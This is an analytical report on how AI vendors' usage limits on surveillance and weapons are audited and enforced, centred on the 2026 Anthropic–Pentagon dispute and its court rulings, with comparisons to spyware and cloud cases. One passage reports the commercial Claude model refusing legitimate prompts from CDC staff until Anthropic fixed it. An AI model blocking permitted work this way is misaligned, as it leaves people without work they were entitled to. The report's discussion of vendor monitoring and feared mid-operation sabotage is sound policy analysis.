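Suppose a vendor somehow obtained complete logs of the profiling project. Under Anthropic's ban, an auditor would mostly have to establish facts, such as how many people the agency profiled and how many of them were Americans. The two sides might still argue over whether 5,000 profiles count as mass surveillance, but that dispute would be about the contract's wording.

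Under a bare lawful-use clause, an auditor could prove very little from the same logs, because the profiles might be legal. The auditor would also need to know how the agency got the data, which legal authority it relied on and what its lawyers had concluded, and would then have to choose an interpretation of the law.

If the auditor used the Pentagon's reading, they would check only whether a lawyer had approved the project beforehand and whether the analysts had stayed within the approval. That check is worthwhile because it would catch an analyst who skipped the lawyers, but it would not have caught the phone-records program, which government lawyers had approved. If the auditor used the vendor's reading, the vendor's lawyers and the government's lawyers would disagree, and only a court could settle the dispute. The vendor's lawyers might never see the opinion they disagreed with, since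 the government can withhold legal advice as privileged even when it isn't classified.

Anthropic's weapons ban would have been harder to audit than its surveillance ban. Whether warfare is autonomous depends on what people do after the model answers, so the auditor would need records from the weapons system and the officers who ran it. An auditor of OpenAI's weapons clause needs the same records and must also judge what law or department policy requires.

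Anthropic's surveillance limit was easier to audit than the terms OpenAI accepted, but Anthropic had no way to check whether it was being followed. OpenAI says it can monitor the system.

Monitoring creates a legal risk for the vendor too. If the vendor sees a doubtful use in its logs and does not object, a court may later treat its silence as evidence that the contract allowed the use.

### The case against letting the vendor look

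The Pentagon has good reasons to keep vendors from seeing its prompts. A log of an intelligence agency's questions would show a foreign spy what the agency was looking for and what it didn't yet know. Each company that holds such a log is another target for spies. Security clearances reduce the risk from vendors' employees, but under US rules a cleared person also needs a work-related reason to see particular secrets, and checking a usage policy may not count as one.

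The government also doubted Anthropic's discretion. Harlow told the court that Michael had questions about how the company safeguarded classified details, and complained that it had made the contract negotiations public. He added that company executives have no place questioning how and why the military uses a technology. That argument goes too far if the contract contains limits, because a supplier that may not ask about a use can't tell whether the customer is keeping the agreement. It makes more sense under a lawful-use clause, where the customer first decides whether a use is lawful.

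Businesses have similar concerns. A law firm's prompts can contain privileged material, and a drug company's can contain safety reports that only certain people may read. Customers told Anthropic that any human reviewer should be one of their own staff, who already have the training and permission. Monitoring also raises a commercial concern. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy and detection methods based on how people use its models, so a customer that allows monitoring may be helping the vendor develop new restrictions.

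These objections are strongest against the vendor's employees reading prompts, and weaker against software that runs inside the customer's network and reports to someone independent of the team it monitors. The Pentagon could, for example, keep the logs under its own keys, run OpenAI's or Anthropic's classifiers on them, and send the warnings to its inspector general, whose staff can hold the necessary clearances. The vendor would receive only a periodic statement of whether the inspector general had found a breach.

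This would protect secrets and still catch some breaches that an agency's managers had approved. It would also leave the vendor relying on an official inside the customer's organization. The defense secretary can legally stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security, although Congress must then receive notice. The vendor would want a contractual right to the same notice, because otherwise it might not be able to tell a canceled audit from one that found no breaches.

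## Ending or suspending the service

A vendor that learns of a forbidden use can object and, if that fails, stop supplying the customer. A customer that can't accept the vendor's limits can also stop using the service. Anthropic and the Pentagon tested these options in 2026, when the Pentagon went far beyond its ordinary right to end a contract.

### Four ways out

The terms below are typical. Other transaction agreements and negotiated commercial contracts can change any of them.

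| Exit | Trigger | Notice | Chance to cure | Transition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government terminates for convenience | Government decides that ending the contract is in its interest | Written notice, which can take effect at once | None, because nobody needs to be at fault | Whatever the contract or the notice provides | Payment for work done and reasonable costs of stopping, but not for lost future profit |
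| Vendor terminates for breach | Customer seriously breaks the contract | Often 30 days | Usually, within the notice period | Often a short time to retrieve data | Vendor can claim unpaid fees and damages |
| Vendor suspends an account or feature | Vendor suspects misuse or a security threat | Often little or none | Service returns when the customer fixes the problem | Usually none | Customer can dispute it, but the contract usually caps damages |
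| Contract expires | The end date passes without renewal | Both sides know the date from the start | None | Only if the contract requires it | Neither side owes anything for not renewing |

The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's limits, and its obvious option was to terminate the contract for convenience. It could have stopped the work, paid what it owed and bought another model.

A vendor has a much weaker right to leave a government contract. It usually has to keep working during a dispute, and under a standard GSA clause for commercial software, it can't revoke or suspend the government's rights on its own and must file a claim instead. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement over a violation, but it hasn't published the clause, so outsiders can't tell how long the Pentagon would have to fix the problem or whether the Pentagon could finish an operation first.

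Suspension is faster than termination, and ordinary customers have little protection against it. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its web hosting over violent posts. Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because another term allowed immediate suspension. Parler was offline for about a month while it found another host.

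The government can suspend work too. Its standard stop-work order lasts up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. The agency must then either cancel the order or end the work.

Letting a contract expire causes the least conflict, and Google left Project Maven this way. But federal contracts often let the agency alone decide whether to extend them, so a vendor may have to stay longer than it planned. Some also require the outgoing contractor to help its successor for up to 90 days.

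### Why termination is a blunt remedy

Suppose a vendor discovers that an agency has profiled one million of the two million residents in its surveillance project. If the vendor gives 30 days' notice and the agency completes 40,000 profiles a day, the agency will finish the other million in 25 days, before the service ends. Even immediate termination would leave the agency with the first million profiles, unless the contract required it to delete them.

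Termination also ends every permitted use. Translators and network defenders at the same agency would lose the model because of a project they may never have heard of, and the vendor would lose the revenue from their use. The customer knows this, so it has little reason to believe a vendor would terminate over a small breach. Suspending only the account behind the profiles would be a better response, but a vendor that sells through an integrator may not know which account that is.

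Some vendors also have no technical way to shut off a service they terminate. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems. If Anthropic had terminated the service, Claude would have kept running until the Pentagon removed it. A copyright suit probably wouldn't have forced the Pentagon to remove it, because US law generally limits copyright owners to money damages when the government infringes.

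Anthropic could have withheld its next model from the Pentagon. This wouldn't have interrupted any operation, but the Pentagon's version would have fallen behind competitors' models within months. Such pressure builds slowly and wouldn't stop a breach already under way.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. This would have been the least disruptive way to end the service, because the Pentagon could have kept using Claude while it prepared a replacement.

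At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

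These threats don't fit together well, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act would imply that it is too important to lose. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a product can be both, and that a defense secretary should worry about depending on a supplier he distrusts. But if Hegseth feared that Anthropic might sabotage its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them would be an odd solution.

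The act lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before others. Under the act's regulations, a company may reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, because it had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. The government could have replied that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for defense work, so its terms were negotiable. No court has decided the question, because the government didn't carry out its threat to use the act.

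An order under the act might have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted. The two restrictions on Claude Gov were purely contractual, so removing them would not have required new engineering. Forcing Anthropic to retrain a model that refused lawful requests would have been legally harder.

### Six months to leave

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic wasn't helpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

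Anthropic pointed out in an emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk and banning other contractors from using it, while also requiring Anthropic to keep providing it. The Pentagon's best defense is that removing a tool suddenly can be more dangerous than keeping it for a while. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was reportedly proposing targets for it through Maven.

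Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Most of these agencies were probably using Claude for office work that another chatbot could do.

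The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices until 1 September, 180 days from 5 March. Vincent reported that in September the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October. The move was probably easier than the delay suggests. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the California court temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the two designations. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, but it may have made the move less urgent.

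Replacing a model inside a system like Maven takes substantial work. The new model needs approval for classified networks and testing on the same tasks. Engineers then have to adjust the prompts and software they built around the old model's behavior. No other frontier language model was approved for classified networks in February, so the Pentagon had let itself become dependent on one company whose terms it disliked.

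The government also kept looking for ways to work with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

The designation threatened to cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon award. Termination for convenience would have lost Anthropic one customer, but the designation and Hegseth's ban also threatened its business with companies that had no complaint about its terms. The company estimated that the government's actions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns.

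### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth used two supply-chain statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Lin in California. It challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, because Congress allows only that court to review actions under that law.

Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor but had no lawful basis for its other actions. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, add harmful functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms fit this definition because they amounted to an operational veto. Lin read the law as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Under Michael's reading, a supplier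 could be considered a potential saboteur just for negotiating stubbornly.

The government's evidence was also thin. Its whole rationale came from Michael's four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, but in court the government fell back on its fear about later models. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it, so no emergency justified acting without notice.

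The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to determine that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones the Pentagon considered. Lin found only boilerplate statements. Department regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract.

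A less intrusive measure was to remove Claude through ordinary purchasing powers. The government replied that these powers wouldn't cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. This is its best argument for needing something stronger than termination, since canceling Anthropic's own contract wouldn't have removed Claude from Palantir's Maven. But Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules seem to provide ways to exclude risky subcontractors.

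Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment as well, because it acted without giving Anthropic a meaningful chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

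Judge Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and granted an injunction, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. The government could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The America First Policy Institute objected to the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, where Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin allowed, but a much weaker reason to bar the vendor from agencies that do no military work.

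### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Section 4713, which Congress passed in 2018, is broader than the older law that Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. This wording can more easily cover a loyal American company.

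Katsas gave three main reasons why the Pentagon could see such a risk in Claude: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and there had been a recent dispute over an overseas operation. The opinion also describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Bloomberg Government reported that at the May argument Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

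The reasoning about refusals seems weak if it rests mainly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention example, which the government cited repeatedly in Lin's court. Lin found no sign that the agency thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously, so the example is little evidence that Anthropic would manipulate Claude against a customer.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 normally requires advance notice, but lets an agency delay it for an urgent national security interest. According to Anthropic's appeal brief, it received a notice on 4 March but didn't see the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

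Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May argument she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported.

The two rulings can partly coexist because they apply different statutes, but they conflict more directly over why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit's account is consistent with the ultimatum, which made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the lawful-use clause. But the government told Lin that it worried about hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the punishment just by accepting the clause.

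Critics of the D.C. Circuit's decision think it read § 4713 too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. The objection has some merit because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. Defenders of the majority can answer that Congress had used "adversary" in the older law and chose "any person" in 2018, presumably for a reason.

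The ruling has worried other suppliers too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Dropping them entirely would go further than the statute, which lets an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts, but not from a contractor's unrelated business.

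On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, partly because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under § 4713 despite Lin's ruling.

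### The trouble with an off switch

Anthropic's lack of access to Claude Gov helped it in court, because it let Lin dismiss the fear of a shutdown during an operation. But it also meant that Anthropic couldn't have stopped the Pentagon from breaking either of the company's bans. If Anthropic had been able to suspend Claude when it saw a breach, the bans would have been much more effective, and Michael's warning would have been technically correct.

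OpenAI has more of this power, because it says it runs and updates its own safety stack. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI's filters look at least as risky as Claude's restrictions, since they too can stop a task a government user has requested. OpenAI accepted the lawful-use clause, so the Pentagon has more reason to trust its intentions, but the clause doesn't change what the filters can do. If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagreed over a blocked request, the Pentagon could start describing the safety stack as a security risk.

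The fear of a supplier's control over a live service has some basis. In 2022 Ukraine made an emergency request to SpaceX to activate its Starlink satellite internet near Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukrainian forces were planning an attack. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later confirmed that the company had refused, and said that agreeing would have made it complicit in a major act of war. SpaceX didn't switch off a working service, but the effect may be much the same for a commander whose drones lose contact near the target.

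A contract can reduce the conflict by making the vendor's power narrower and more predictable. It could let the vendor suspend one named feature or one office's account, but not the whole service. The vendor could also promise to keep a deployed model available for a fixed period but remain free to withhold the next version. The customer would know in advance what it might lose, and a suspension under published terms would look much less like the covert sabotage that Lin thought § 3252 was about. The drawback is that a long notice period would let the customer finish a short project before the suspension begins.

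A second supplier also makes a vendor's power to suspend service less dangerous. If the Pentagon can move a task from OpenAI's model to Google's within a day, it can tolerate OpenAI suspending that task. It can also ignore OpenAI's objection more easily, because the work will continue on Google's model.

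## Which design has changed what customers do

A limit on use has clearly changed what a customer does if the customer wanted the forbidden use, the contract or the vendor's software stopped it, and the customer didn't get the same result from another supplier. A ban on something nobody wanted to do has no effect. If the customer switches to a competitor, the vendor has kept its own product out of the project, but the people it hoped to protect are no better off.

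This test misses some effects. An official who drops an idea after reading a usage policy may leave no record. Switching suppliers can take months or leave the customer with a worse tool, and the delay may protect some people. Lawful-use clauses are especially hard to test, because an official who obeys one does only what the law already required.

The public evidence comes mostly from individual cases that became known because someone leaked, sued or complained, or because a vendor published them. It is therefore more likely to include dramatic breaches than cases where customers quietly complied.

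### Claude in the Iran war

US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the attack on Iran that began on 28 February, hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Anthropic's policy for defense work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so this use would have broken the policy only if people had not made the final decisions about targets.

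Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together instead of recommending targets directly. Several of Maven's functions are older than any language model. The Washington Post's report, which The News International carried, relied on three people familiar with the system and described Claude as embedded in it, which fits either account.

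In both accounts, a person still approves the target. Defense One writes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target, which is stricter than the wording of Directive 3000.09. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether targeting was legal. That would matter for lawful-use clauses, which depend on the customer's judgment of the law.

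On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Amnesty International counted at least 120 children among more than 150 dead. The building had once belonged to a neighboring Iranian base, which fenced it off sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school ended up on the target list.

Amodei didn't know what part Claude had played, but he told Bloomberg in June that he thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision", and so had not violated Anthropic's policies. The Next Web objects that he can't know whether the military obeyed the principle if he doesn't know how the model was used. This is mostly right, though Amodei could reasonably infer compliance, without verifying it, from how Maven normally works. Amnesty International USA later complained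 that there was still no further information about AI's possible role in the strike.

Anthropic's ban wouldn't have changed much about this campaign even if the military had followed it perfectly. The Pentagon wanted to find targets very quickly and have a person approve them, which the ban allowed. The Next Web reports 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, said, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" He warned that adding Claude could weaken human judgment.

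Anthropic's limits seem to have caused some practical difficulties before the war. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that the bans had large gray areas and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses or have Claude "unexpectedly block certain applications". The complaint may also point to some refusals, but it doesn't show that either ban stopped a surveillance program or an autonomous weapon.

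Anthropic probably couldn't have stopped the targeting work by withdrawing, either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### Moving the work to other models

The Pentagon eventually replaced Claude. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago", Vincent reported. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story reprinted by Prensa Libre, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October.

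The BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude had still been in active use for data analysis the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). Michael could be right about Maven if the remaining work was on other systems. Otherwise, he exaggerated how far the move had gone. Either way, the Pentagon missed Hegseth's goal of finishing by the end of August.

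The replacement seems to have gone fairly well. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS it hadn't hampered operations. Palantir sells Maven, so Sankar had an obvious reason to say so. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both.

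Michael's praise was about quality and speed. To show that the lawful-use clauses had changed what the Pentagon does, he would need to name something ChatGPT or Grok now does that Anthropic's bans had prevented. Better performance could have justified the switch even if the companies had signed identical terms.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that GenAI.mil added two more models on unclassified networks on 31 August. But having several models doesn't make the government's tools as good as commercial ones. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence that Claude itself was better.

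Palantir took over the work on Project Maven after Google left in 2018, and the project grew from a tool for analyzing video into a system that generates targets, matches them with munitions and assesses the damage. Google's withdrawal kept Google out of the project for a while but did not stop the project from expanding.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, the commercial Claude model stopped a government customer from doing something it wanted to do by refusing some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency presumably asks many questions about dangerous diseases, and there is good reason for a model for the general public to handle those cautiously.

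The refusals took effect without anyone having to interpret a contract. Staff noticed the problem as soon as the model declined, and the agency didn't have to go to court to resolve it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an email from the later Pentagon negotiations described the problem as "now almost resolved". The court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's solution.

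The technical control worked quickly, but it stopped work that Anthropic was willing to support. The episode is good evidence that refusals can change what employees do with a model, but much weaker evidence that they can stop a determined agency, because Anthropic removed the obstacle once it understood the customer's purpose.

The Department of Health and Human Services barred its employees from using Claude after Trump's order in 2026. ChatGPT Enterprise and Google Gemini remained available, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. But an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, told NOTUS that "there is no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work. The employee had spent a year helping train reviewers to write prompts for it.

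That is one person's view, and the government, not a vendor's limit, caused the loss. Still, it suggests that switching can be disruptive even when two competitors are already installed. A vendor's refusal probably has more effect on specialized work, where its model is clearly better and the staff have learned to use it, than on drafting emails.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft suspended part of a military customer's service. The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

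In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms. After the August report, it ordered a new review, which examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without opening the customer's files. The new review found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

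On 25 September Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for the unit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the Guardian had information the company couldn't get itself because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including for cybersecurity.

This case meets most of the test. The unit wanted the service, the terms forbade the use, and Microsoft ended its part in that use. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The suspension probably delayed the unit and cost it some money. There is much less reason to think it ended the surveillance, and an Israeli official said the military's capabilities were unharmed.

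### Project Nimbus

Israel had already tried to protect itself against this kind of suspension. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Google and Amazon worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the same three news organizations reported, partly from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their ordinary terms of service. A company that broke this rule would face financial penalties and a lawsuit.

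According to that report, Israeli officials wanted these terms because employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw. Google has said that Nimbus isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. It is therefore unclear whether Unit 8200 could have moved its archive into Nimbus, or whether the contract would have covered any transfer to Amazon.

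The reported terms are still useful evidence that the customer thought vendors might use their suspension rights, since it would otherwise have had little reason to negotiate them away. But they also show that a large government's most effective response to a vendor-defined limit is to buy from a company that agrees not to enforce one.

### Spyware sold for lawful use

Spyware companies have sold products under use restrictions for longer than AI companies have. The Israeli company NSO sells Pegasus, which can secretly take over a phone, only to governments. Its contracts allowed customers to use Pegasus only to investigate terrorism and serious crime, and let NSO cut them off for misuse. These terms are narrower than a clause allowing every lawful use, but they also rely on the customer to decide whom it may lawfully target.

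The restriction had some effect. Court papers released in 2024 in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO showed that NSO had disconnected ten customers for abuse. By then, though, researchers had found Pegasus on the phones of many journalists and dissidents. The disconnections show that NSO sometimes enforced its terms, but they don't show how many forbidden uses it missed or tolerated.

In 2020 NSO learned that a customer might have used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyers in London. Cherie Blair, an NSO adviser, warned the lawyers. An English court later found that agents of the ruler, Sheikh Mohammed, had hacked their phones, though he denied knowing about it. NSO ended the contract, but only after the hacking had taken place.

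The vendor's own government can also reverse a cut-off. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel's defense ministry had declined to renew Saudi Arabia's Pegasus license because of abuse, and that the Saudi system had begun to fail without maintenance. After Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the ministry reversed its decision, and NSO soon had the system running again.

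Paragon, a competitor, had stricter terms, which prohibited customers from using its spyware, Graphite, against journalists and civil society. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people that someone had targeted them with Graphite, including the Italian journalist Francesco Cancellato and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Within days, the press reported that Paragon had cut off Italy as a customer.

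An Italian parliamentary committee concluded in June that the intelligence services had monitored the activists lawfully. It found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato. The first finding would have been a strong defense for Italy under a bare lawful-use clause, but under Paragon's terms the monitoring could be a breach even if it was legal. This is probably the clearest example of the two designs leading to different results for the same conduct.

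Paragon and Italy disagree about how their contract ended. Paragon said it had offered a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had ended the contract when Italy refused. The Italian authorities said the check would have exposed sensitive information to a foreign company, and that both sides had agreed to end the contract. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found Graphite on the phone of one of Cancellato's colleagues, but didn't establish which government was responsible.

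Italy could turn to other spyware companies, several of which are Italian. But spyware vendors have one advantage over Anthropic. Phone makers keep fixing the security flaws that spyware exploits, so spyware soon gets worse unless its vendor keeps updating it, whereas a copy of Claude on a classified network keeps working as before without updates.

### Banned commercial accounts

Vendors act fastest against ordinary accounts on their own servers. They detect the use, interpret the policy and close the account, often without outside review. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic forbids this in its terms and doesn't sell Claude in China.

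Anthropic also described services that resell access through large networks of accounts and replace each account it bans. Bans therefore made the copying more expensive and less convenient, but closing one account didn't stop the customer behind it.

The same month, OpenAI reported that a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's plan. OpenAI banned the account.

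The user clearly wanted the forbidden use, and the refusal kept the model from helping, but the campaign apparently went ahead by other means. A lawful-use clause that deferred to Chinese law might well have allowed the request, since that law is unlikely to forbid the police from running such a campaign for the state.

These reports are limited evidence because vendors choose which cases to publish and have an interest in looking vigilant. A count of banned accounts measures how active a vendor is, and one person can open several accounts. Most published cases involve people who hide what they are doing, so the cases reveal little about how a hospital or a bank behaves when it disagrees with a usage policy but wants to keep its account.

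### Publicity, staff protest and competitors

| Case | Limit | How the issue came to light | Who decided | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Iran | No lethal autonomous warfare | Press reports of use in targeting; no established breach | Pentagon | Nothing known | Pentagon moved to other models |
| Claude at the health agency | Safeguards for the general public | Staff met refusals | The model | Some prompts | Anthropic fixed the problem |
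| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | No mass surveillance of civilians | Press investigation | Microsoft | Some storage and AI services | Unit reportedly moved its data |
| NSO and Dubai | Terrorism and serious crime only | Suspected hacking reached NSO | NSO | Pegasus contract, after the hacking | Court confirmed the hacking |
| Paragon and Italy | No targeting of journalists or civil society | WhatsApp's warnings | Disputed | Access to Graphite | Italian committee found the monitoring of activists lawful |
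| ChatGPT and the influence campaign | No covert influence operations | OpenAI's monitoring | The model, then OpenAI | Help with the plan | Campaign apparently went ahead |

Publicity could explain some of these results better than the contracts do. Microsoft found no breach until journalists described one in detail, and Paragon reportedly acted within days of WhatsApp's warnings. A skeptic could say that both companies acted to limit damage to their reputations and used the clause only as a respectable reason.

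A comparison with Nimbus suggests that the contract matters too, because a company under pressure can act more easily if its contract allows it to. Google also faced years of bad publicity over its work for Israel, and it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins in 2024. Microsoft faced similar protests, including one in Smith's office a month before the suspension. Microsoft had terms it could enforce, and it suspended some services. Google had reportedly agreed not to suspend Israel's access, and it did not suspend it. The comparison is imperfect, because journalists had far more specific evidence about Microsoft.

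Staff protest can also work without a usage clause. Google's employees persuaded it to give up Project Maven although the Pentagon hadn't broken a usage limit. Protest seems most effective at changing which contracts a company accepts, because employees know what their employer sells but rarely know how customers use it in classified work.

Publicity also changed OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon. Tillipman attributes the stricter surveillance wording of 2 March to the public backlash, which included the open letter from OpenAI and Google employees and a user boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Altman admitted the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

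Anthropic's limits may therefore have had more effect on its competitor's contract than on the Pentagon's conduct. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the lawful-use clause, the public would have had no stricter example to compare with OpenAI's deal. The Pentagon replaced Claude, but by then OpenAI, one of the new suppliers, had tightened the wording of its surveillance ban. It is unknown whether the tighter wording has led any analyst to drop a project.

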